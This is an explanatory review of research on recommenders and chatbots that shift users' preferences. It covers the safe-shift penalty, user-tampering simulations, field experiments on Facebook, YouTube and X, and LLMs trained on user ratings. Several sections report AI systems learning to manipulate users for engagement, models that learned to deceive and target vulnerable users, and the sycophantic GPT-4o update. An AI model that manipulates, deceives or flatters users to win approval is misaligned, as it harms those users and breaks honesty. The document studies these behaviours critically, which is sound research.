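In the two-post recommender, we can count expected clicks as engagement. Two political posts earn 1.1 clicks from a reader they have made partisan but would earn 0.6 from a reader who stayed neutral, so D is 0.5. For two news posts, D is 0.

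D measures how much of the engagement depends on the change in preferences, which isn't quite the same as how far preferences have moved. Changes that don't affect the value of the items the user picks don't affect D. D can be negative if those items would have a higher value under the safe preferences.

The penalized objective subtracts the distance from both safe shifts:

Σ_t E[r(θ_t^π, x_t^π)] − ν_1 D(θ^π, θ_0) − ν_2 D(θ^π, θ^nat).

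Each D contains the engagement term, so apart from a constant factor the objective is a weighted sum of three scores, which rate the same picks by the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about the value of a preference change. They weight the three scores equally in their experiments, which corresponds to setting ν_1 and ν_2 to 1/3. If the two-post reader would stay neutral under both safe shifts, two political posts score 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.3 and two news posts score 2.4, so the penalty is just strong enough to change the recommendation.

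A path-specific agent plans as if its actions did not change the user's preferences, whereas this recommender plans using predictions of what the user will choose after their preferences change. The recommender therefore still has an instrumental control incentive over those preferences, as does one with Carey's impact measure.

### A test in which manipulation pays

Checking the estimates requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two point the same way. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Users expect future slates of recommended items to resemble the current one, and they drift toward preferences that would make those slates more enjoyable.

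The researchers also made β depend on the user's preferences, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near the peaks choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This reflects Russell's worry that a recommender gains by making people predictable.

The data consisted of 10,000 interactions of 10 steps each, 7,500 of them used for training. Half came from a recommender that showed randomly chosen types of slate, and half from one that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. The second recommender is close to the random recommender that defines natural preferences, so those preferences were probably easier to estimate from this data than they would be from a company's logs.

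On interactions it hadn't trained on, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the simulation's true rules. It also predicted how the population's preferences would drift under the random recommender. It was somewhat less accurate at predicting how a user's preferences would have changed under another recommender.

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with and without the penalty, first directly on the true simulated users. The table gives totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

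| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by driving users away from their initial preferences and into one small region of preference space. Users drifted toward the opposite region under the random recommender. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as reinforcement learning, but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

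The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of almost 30%, and it puts the penalized recommender below the ordinary myopic one. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

In practice, nobody could train a recommender on the true users, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the learned user model and tested them on the true simulated users. Reinforcement learning then reached a sum of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The penalty worked nearly as well as it had with training on the true users.

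The learned model was less reliable for checking a recommender. It estimated the sum for the unpenalized recommender trained on it at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. It still ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, which is the comparison that matters most, but it got the order of the two penalized ones wrong. Its largest error made the worst recommender look better than it was, whereas an auditor would prefer errors that make a recommender look worse.

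These results show that the method can work if its assumptions hold. They aren't evidence that real recommenders shift preferences, because the researchers built the environment to reward manipulation. The penalized recommenders were also trained to maximize the sum, so a higher sum shows that the training succeeded but doesn't show whether users are better off.

The choice model is another weak point. In the main tests, the network used the same formula, with the same values of β, as the simulated users. Estimates stayed good when the network's values of β were somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew. A worse choice model also predicted choices less well, which a company could check in its own data. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate. Like other methods that learn from behaviour, this one can't separate lasting preferences from passing moods.

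*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) finds that a penalty for harm may have no effect on the best policy if the recommender ignores how users' preferences change.

### User tampering

Carroll and colleagues gave recommenders an incentive to manipulate users by making some preferences more predictable than others. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, instead used an effect that has some support from social media research, in which seeing many posts from the opposing side can make people more partisan. Their simulation is the Q-learning one that the survey *Causal Machine Learning* describes.

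User tampering occurs when a recommender manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can influence users' preferences and would gain by doing so. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make from the same training if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This test resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention, except that it compares the results of two training runs.

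Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule for counting clicks. Changing a user alters how they respond to the next post, which is part of the transition function, so the recommender gains reward through the user's behaviour while the rule stays the same.

For this reason, they argue, direct learning and counterfactual reward learning don't carry over to recommenders. Both require that the person's hidden preferences don't affect how the observed state develops, but a recommender's state consists largely of users' reactions. They consider a frozen model of preferences more promising, but keeping it up to date requires a forecast of how preferences would change naturally, which Carroll and colleagues try to supply.

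In the simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Right-wing posts gradually raise this user's probability of clicking on left-wing ones, up to 0.75. The recommender sees only how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked on.

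With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the interaction inferring their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't react to opposing posts, and the recommender showed them what they already preferred. The same strategy appeared with four kinds of users not included in its training.

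The arithmetic is much like that of the two-post example. Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones reduces expected clicks by about 2.4. If those posts push the user to the limit, each later left-wing post earns an extra 0.35 clicks, so seven of them make up the loss.

Yet a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a comparable one was available. One could also read it more hopefully, since a designer in this environment could give up tampering with little loss of reward.

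The researchers describe their environment as highly abstracted, and they used a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. Large companies generally use deep neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether commercial training would find the same strategy.

### Pleasing people by moving them

A recommender may also change people without any elaborate strategy. In the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, preferences move toward content a person likes and away from content they dislike. Preferences θ_t and items q_t are again directions, and each recommendation changes preferences to

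θ_t + η(θ_t · q_t)q_t,

rescaled to length 1. The product θ_t · q_t is the person's affinity for the item, and η says how impressionable they are.

Suppose a person's affinity for an item is 0.5 and η is 1. If the recommender keeps showing the item, the affinity rises to 0.76, then 0.92, then 0.98. The affinity also rises for any other item the person likes even a little, and Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeating such an item forever loses only a bounded total amount compared with a perfect match at every step. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender has learned what its users like, because repeating a tolerable item can also produce high ratings by shifting their preferences toward it.

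If the recommender gives each person the closest available item, everyone near that item ends up with the same preferences. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It removes the differences between people with roughly similar tastes, though it needn't polarize the population as a whole.

They therefore consider a different objective, which rewards the recommender for θ_t · θ_0, the similarity between a person's present and initial preferences. Always showing the closest item does badly because it steadily pulls the person toward that item. A random mixture can do much better. If someone's taste lies halfway between folk and jazz, and the recommender shows each genre half the time, the two pulls cancel on average, provided the two directions are less than 90° apart.

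In general, the designers choose probabilities so that the main direction of the mixture (the leading eigenvector of E[qqᵀ]) is θ_0. This is possible only if the available items are varied enough. If people also become less impressionable over time, and some further technical conditions hold, the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, compared with linearly for a single fixed item. The designers also need to know θ_0. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the designers can recover it from ratings, although each recommendation used to measure it shifts the person's preferences a little.

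In the model, only recommendations change people's preferences, so keeping preferences fixed only cancels the recommender's influence. Real people's preferences also change for other reasons, so the same objective would lock in their existing preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which is one reason they don't rely on initial preferences alone.

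### Which psychology to assume

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that researchers often choose such rules of change without psychological evidence. They turn three well-known effects into rules, where v_t is the recommended item and γ is a number between 0 and 1:

- Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. Their preferences change by γ(v_t − θ_t), which moves them part of the way toward the item.
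- Under operant conditioning, preferences move toward an item that was better than expected and away from one that was worse. The size of the move depends on the size of the surprise.
- Under hedonic adaptation, preferences change by γ(θ̄ − θ_t), which returns them to a personal baseline θ̄ whatever the recommender shows.

If someone who dislikes sport keeps seeing it, the mere-exposure effect predicts that they will come to like it more, while hedonic adaptation predicts no lasting change. Operant conditioning could predict that they will like it more or less, depending on what they expected.

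Laboratory studies have found that exposure can increase or decrease how much people like something. In an experiment with fictitious products, each additional viewing raised people's rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in.

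The choice of rule also affects which preferences count as natural. With mere exposure, random recommendations pull people's preferences in every direction, and in the simulations of Curmei and colleagues those preferences end up scattered around zero. At γ = 0.1, an initial taste would on average shrink to about 35% of its strength in ten steps. If someone's natural preferences are close to zero, they value every item at about zero, so scoring recommendations by those preferences, as Carroll and colleagues do, would hardly favour one over another.

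Curmei and colleagues criticize Carroll and colleagues for basing their simulated users on an economic theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it applies less to the method, because the theory was used only to generate the users, and the network learns from the logs how preferences change.

They also show that two common measures of quality can reward manipulation. One of their recommenders shows only items in the direction the user's preferences last moved, which makes the user circle through the range of tastes faster. It does worse than a standard recommender when preferences are fixed, but when preferences shift through mere exposure, it does better on both average ratings and diversity of consumption. A company that tracked only engagement and diversity would then choose the recommender that deliberately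 changes its users' preferences.

Curmei and colleagues didn't test their rules on data from a real recommender, but the rules make different predictions. Mere exposure implies fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while operant conditioning implies swings between enthusiasm and boredom. The researchers haven't seen such swings described in the psychological literature, and they suggest such a mismatch may mean their formula is wrong.

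### Real logs and artificial users

Real logs make it hard to tell whether a preference has changed or was there all along. Someone who has watched three thrillers and picks a fourth may have acquired the taste from the first three, or may have already liked thrillers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem in economics back to work from 1981. The usual remedy is a model that lets people differ in their tastes and also lets each choice affect the next.

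*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that recommendation algorithms can be biased even if users' preferences never change, so a narrowing feed doesn't prove that users' tastes are narrowing.

Stated preferences could help if companies kept a record of them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyses a news app's logs from January to June 2026, together with 1,583 user profiles. Users had to enter their interests when they joined and could revise them later, which provides better evidence of their preferences than clicks. But the available table holds only each user's current profile. A reader who added politics in March looks the same as one who chose it on the first day, and nobody can compare the revision with what the app had recommended before it. The logs also omit some of what the app showed people.

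Other researchers simulate users with language models. *Mirroring Users* (2025) defines a simulator as a probability distribution over the items on a list, given a user's profile and history, and trains a language model to match real choices. This resembles the choice predictor of Carroll and colleagues, without a separate model of preferences. The simulator can forecast what people will click on under a new recommender, but a designer would still have to extract preferences from it to apply the safe-shift penalty.

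*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users who each start with a profile drawn from a real person's history and update it after each round of recommendations. The design preserves the original preferences as an anchor, so how far these users drift depends partly on how firmly the researchers anchor them, much as it depends on η or γ in the older models. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists several similar simulations of polarization and notes evidence that language models reproduce some patterns in people's survey answers. This evidence is some reason to take the simulations seriously, though matching answers at one time is easier than matching how a person changes over months.

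Other traits of artificial users can also affect their simulated preferences. Designers usually give these users one set of attributes for what they like and another for how long they browse (their activity), and assume that the two stay separate, but *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) shows that the activity trait interferes with the simulated preferences and distorts evaluations based on the users' satisfaction. A designer who relied on such a simulator could mistake a difference in how long people browse for a difference in what they want.

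## What has been observed in real systems and real users

With real people, nobody has to choose a rule for how preferences change, as the designers of simulated users do. But people's preferences are hard to observe, and so are the reasons a deployed system shows them what it does. To say that a real system reshapes people because it profits from doing so is to make three claims at once:

1. The system changes what people want or think.
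2. The change raises the system's score.
3. Training selected the behaviour because the change raised the score.

All of these claims are true by construction in the two-post example, but each needs its own evidence in a real feed. A randomized experiment can show that political posts turn users into partisans. Showing that this change increases clicks requires comparing users who have changed with users who haven't, while both see the same posts. Even then, the system may show so many political posts only because users would click on them even if their views hadn't changed. Finding out why the system shows them requires examining its training or repeating the training under different conditions.

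Most experiments on real users test only whether people change, and they mostly measure political opinions. These aren't quite preferences, since a new fact or a bad mood can change an opinion. A recommender would gain most from changing what people like to look at, which these experiments rarely measure.

### Taking things out of the feed

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook, ran a set of experiments with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis. One experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether people's views would soften if they saw less from their own political side. For three months, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups further down the feeds of about half of 23,377 Facebook users.

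Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The users also saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. The researchers had committed in advance to measuring eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

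The users reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that a more mixed feed had not weakened their taste for such posts. However, the posts that remained visible may have been the most appealing ones.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports another of the experiments, which gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge didn't change significantly. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to the science news service Scimex, this cut political news by more than half and reduced users' knowledge of the news, again with no significant effect on polarization.

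The chronological feed also provides some evidence that the platforms' score depends on the ranking itself. People spent less time on the platforms once the ranking stopped, although their attitudes stayed about the same. Years of ranked feeds may already have changed those attitudes, but any such change was not enough to maintain the extra time without the ranking.

### Adding slant on an imitation YouTube

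In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided. They built a website that looked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. The balanced version recommended two videos from each side, while the slanted version recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

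People's viewing choices depended on what the site offered. Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. But choosing at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so these shifts aren't evidence that anyone's taste had changed.

The slanted recommendations barely changed opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, they had a significant effect in only two cases, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. They also detected some persuasion from the opening video, which the researchers chose, so the survey was able to measure changes in opinion.

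The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders lead people to ever more extreme content. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Which kind of sequence they saw made no detectable difference to their opinions.

The recommendations affected viewing time more than opinions. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted, although the slant had no detectable effect on their opinions. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the recommendations were slanted. A recommender that maximized watch time would therefore have a strong incentive to adjust the slant of its recommendations, even if it couldn't change anyone's opinions.

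These were single sessions, and the recommendations didn't draw on each person's viewing history. Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find that a feed can change political feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, they used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation. *Science* published the study in 2025.

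A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days with their ordinary feeds, some of the 1,256 participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while others had extra hostile posts from their own side added at random positions. Each group had its own control group.

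Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Both changes are small on this scale, and both intervals nearly reach zero, though Piccardi and colleagues compare each change with about three years of rising hostility between American parties.

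In short surveys inside the feed, users shown more hostile posts also reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale, and those shown fewer reported about 5 points less. In the survey after the experiment, the effects on emotion were no longer significant. The change in warmth remained, but nobody checked whether it lasted for months.

If hostility also increased engagement, a click-maximizer would have a reason to spread it. The 2024 version of the study found that extra hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Participants shown the extra posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that hostility doesn't increase engagement. It also wasn't designed to separate people's reactions to the hostile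 posts from any increase in engagement caused by their colder feelings.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

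The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
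| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5% level except those on partisanship and hostility, and no effect in the right-hand column is significant. People who had the algorithm switched on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift.

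The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organizations 58% less often. People who started using it began to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed. At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that if the new algorithm users went back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

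Users choose what to see when they choose whom to follow, so among these experiments this result comes closest to a shift in the kind of preference a recommender could profit from. But it may only reflect discovery, since someone who has always liked such commentators can't follow one until they learn that the person exists.

The difference between switching on and switching off may also reflect who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. These users were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the difference, but these users may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as having a stronger wish to control what they see.

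### How the null and positive results fit together

A shortage of participants doesn't explain why the Facebook experiments detected no effect. The smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out was 0.12 standard deviations, about the size of the change in opinions on X, and most of their estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

A better explanation is that the experiments switched off ranking or reduced like-minded content for people who had already used Facebook for years. If a feed has already changed someone's opinions and the list of accounts they follow, switching off the ranking doesn't reverse either change. Nyhan and colleagues had warned that seeing less like-minded content might not reduce polarization as much as seeing more would increase it, but they chose to reduce such content partly for ethical reasons. X users' opinions also didn't change when their algorithm was switched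 off, which fits this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues add that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce polarization, perhaps because it removed the accounts they followed as well as the ranking.

The experiments also differed in the content they changed. Posts from like-minded friends may not be about politics, and political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with plenty of politics in their feeds and moved only the most hostile posts. That may be why their experiment changed warmth toward the other party, while switching on X's whole algorithm did not. Views about a recent criminal investigation are probably also easier to change than party membership.

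*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes an experiment that asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. They felt worse about the other side after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. It is unclear whether such reactions to individual tweets add up to a lasting change, and the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment faded.

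None of these experiments can measure the effect of giving everyone on a platform a ranked feed. If ranking gives angry posts more reach, people may write more of them, and then even users with a chronological feed see more angry posts. Both groups in an experiment are exposed to this change, so comparing them can't measure its effect.

### Do click-maximizers reshape their users?

Russell claimed that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will change people's preferences to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. The X experiment supports part of this claim by showing that a commercial feed can change political opinions, but it fits the rest less well. If the algorithm had pushed each user toward whichever extreme made them easiest to predict, Democrats should have moved left, but their views hardly changed. Neither partisanship nor hostility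 between parties increased. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, so the rightward shift may not have come from maximizing clicks.

The X experiment also didn't test whether the users who changed became more predictable, or clicked more because they had changed. Engagement rose when the algorithm was on, but the algorithm also showed people posts that were more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People may have stayed longer simply because the posts were more entertaining.

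A common reply to Russell is that many deployed systems have predicted only immediate responses, such as whether the user will click on the next post. Such a system may still change people as a side effect, because a post that gets a click can also make its reader angrier.

The reply is a good objection to the claim that every click-maximizer has learned a strategy for radicalizing people. It is weaker when applied to systems that predict longer-term outcomes, such as watch time over a whole session, and to companies that repeatedly keep whichever version retains the most users, because both practices in effect optimize over a longer period.

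Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts of YouTube videos and found that recommendations didn't become more extreme as one followed them. Extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. They also cite an experiment with automated accounts that started with the viewing histories of real users. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon stopped reflecting its past. One would expect a recommender that had learned to cultivate extremists to keep showing them extreme videos for longer. But YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so later data can't rule out that the earlier version cultivated extremists.

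Overall, the evidence supports Russell's later, more cautious wording that such algorithms "may" be contributing to polarization, but not the stronger claim that they have learned to make people extreme because extreme people are profitable.

### Chatbots that learn from ratings

Researchers can test the effect of training more directly with language models because they can train the models themselves. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception.

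Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else appropriately. This is fairly strong evidence that training on user feedback can select for manipulation where manipulation earns better ratings. However, the models tested are now several generations old, and the researchers decided how vulnerable the simulated users were. The models also learned to win approval, which doesn't require changing anyone's preferences.

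The null results for feeds could miss an effect confined to a group as small as that 2%. If a feed shifted 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left the rest alone, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, well below the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. They also found no effects in the subgroups they examined, but that search could detect a vulnerable group only if they had measured the trait that makes people vulnerable.

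A milder version of the problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

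In this case, training pushed a model toward what users approve of, although OpenAI had made several changes at once, which makes the cause harder to isolate. It is not evidence that users' preferences changed, because someone can enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant and still want the business to make money.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found a severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so training a model on those ratings could push it in a harmful direction.

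But this is a correlation, and it may arise because people who come to a chatbot for comfort both give higher ratings and are easier to mislead. Some users acted on false beliefs that the model had validated, but the study found no completed case of distorted values, so it doesn't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

Studies of how persuasive language models are measure their ability to change people's minds, not their incentive to do so. If a model is told to argue for a position and its readers change their minds, this shows that it can persuade them, but the motive came from the instruction. An equally persuasive model has no incentive to change anyone if its objective doesn't reward it for doing so, while a recommender may have a strong incentive to change its users but little ability to act on it.

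### A study that could show selection

To test whether training selects a real system for changing people, researchers would need to train it both with and without the opportunity to profit from the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison to define when a simulated recommender exploits user tampering. A version with real people might work as follows, using a preference that is harmless to change, such as taste in music:

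1. Train several copies of a recommender on ordinary feedback from people who use it for months.
2. Train other copies in the same way, except that the feedback on later songs comes from people with similar initial tastes who haven't heard the earlier recommendations. These copies can learn which songs people like, but they gain nothing by changing anyone's taste.
3. Give each kind of recommender to new users chosen at random, and give another group a fixed selection of songs. Survey everyone's tastes before, immediately afterwards and some weeks later, and keep the answers out of training.
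4. Play all the users the same new songs and compare how much they listen.

If the ordinary recommenders change people's tastes more than the others do, and the change makes people listen more to the same songs, the natural conclusion is that training selected the recommenders for this effect. If both kinds change tastes equally, the change is a side effect of recommending popular music. Each kind needs to be trained several times because two training runs can differ by chance.

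The design has two weaknesses. People with similar tastes at the start still differ, so the feedback in the second step would be less accurate. That could make those recommenders worse for reasons unrelated to changing anyone's tastes. People may also listen more in the final step out of habit, without any change in taste, so the surveys are necessary.

Such a study would also have to be large. If only 2% of people are susceptible and their tastes move by one standard deviation, a simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. Surveying people's tastes beforehand would reduce that number. Few academics could recruit so many people for months, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020.

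## Which changes of preference are acceptable

A study of that kind could show that training had selected a recommender for changing people's taste in music, but not whether the change was bad for them. A good music teacher also changes what pupils want to hear, and may earn more because the pupils keep coming back.

Many institutions exist partly to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that education should shape desire, and note that public health treats the wish to smoke as a legitimate target for change. A therapist may help someone stop wanting a drink every evening. A rule against all influence would stop teachers and therapists as well as propagandists. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. Researchers have proposed several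 ways to tell the two apart, but each has trouble with some cases.

### Where preferences would have gone anyway

A designer can avoid ranking preferences by asking how they would have developed without the agent. The natural-shift objective of Carroll and colleagues scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have held at that time under the inaction policy, π_noop:

U_NS = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

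Like a policy baseline in a path-specific objective, this approach avoids lock-in by keeping up with changes in preference that would have happened anyway, such as a teenager growing out of video games. But it doesn't stop the agent from influencing people. Derek, the would-be poet, would have kept his ambition if the agent had done nothing, so the agent still pushes him into a life he hates.

The constrained objective rules this out. It maximizes real-time reward, but considers only policies that leave the course of preferences exactly as it would have been:

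P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The rule protects Derek, but it permits so little else that the agent follows the inaction policy in all five of the small examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate. A maths tutor would break the rule if the lessons led a pupil to enjoy algebra. The rule also constrains only the resulting preferences. If an assistant's good advice would make Alice fonder of running, the assistant could comply by disparaging running while giving the advice.

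Both objectives depend on what "without the agent" means. For a video recommender, it could mean no recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or a world where nobody had built such systems. These aren't equivalent. For example, a viewer who loses only her own feed still hears from friends about the videos in theirs, which wouldn't happen if nobody had built such systems.

Even in their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to choose a default. They picked honest news because they expect that a site ranking posts by users' votes would show it, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had picked clickbait, the constraint would have required the recommender to disillusion its readers. Kanwal and Tran let the comparison vary with the setting. For example, designers might compare a tutoring system with a human tutor rather than with no tutor.

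It is also unclear why we should defer at all to the preferences a person would have had without the agent. Parents, advertisers and other apps would still have influenced the person, and someone with a gambling addiction might have stayed addicted. Comparing the two outcomes can show what the agent changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline helps to limit manipulation but isn't enough where the existing course is itself harmful, as with addiction, discrimination or violence.

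Their own proposal is less strict. It allows some influence, but limits its total amount and its speed. If π_0 is the baseline policy and d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, then

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t]), with Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B and every Δ_t ≤ δ_max.

This leaves room for the maths tutor. But it allows the therapist and the propagandist the same amount of influence, and Kanwal and Tran leave the limits B and δ_max for others to set. The formula also compares averages. Suppose a system gives a centrist an even chance of becoming a left-wing or a right-wing extremist. The average position is still centrist, so the measured influence may be zero.

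### What people would want if they knew better

Another option is to choose one set of preferences, θ*, and score everything by it. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged objective:

U_PR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The usual candidate for θ* is what the person would want if they were better informed. This is plausible when someone's wishes rest on a plain mistake. Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting them changes what the students want. It would be odd for a tutor to keep serving the mistaken preference.

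Present preferences can be suspect for reasons other than ignorance. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. A woman whose family has always ruled out university may sincerely not want to go, and an assistant that serves her present preferences will help keep her at home.

Elster contrasted unplanned adaptation to circumstances with deliberately training oneself to want less. But even unplanned adaptation can be healthy. If a runner loses a leg and gradually comes to care more about chess, it would be cruel for an assistant to keep serving his old ambition to run.

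Some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to define the ideal judge. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an observer who knows everything. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed going by what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to find such preferences, and expect neither to work. One is to infer them from ordinary feedback, which requires a correct model of people's biases. The other is to ask people who are in the ideal state, but nobody can reach it.

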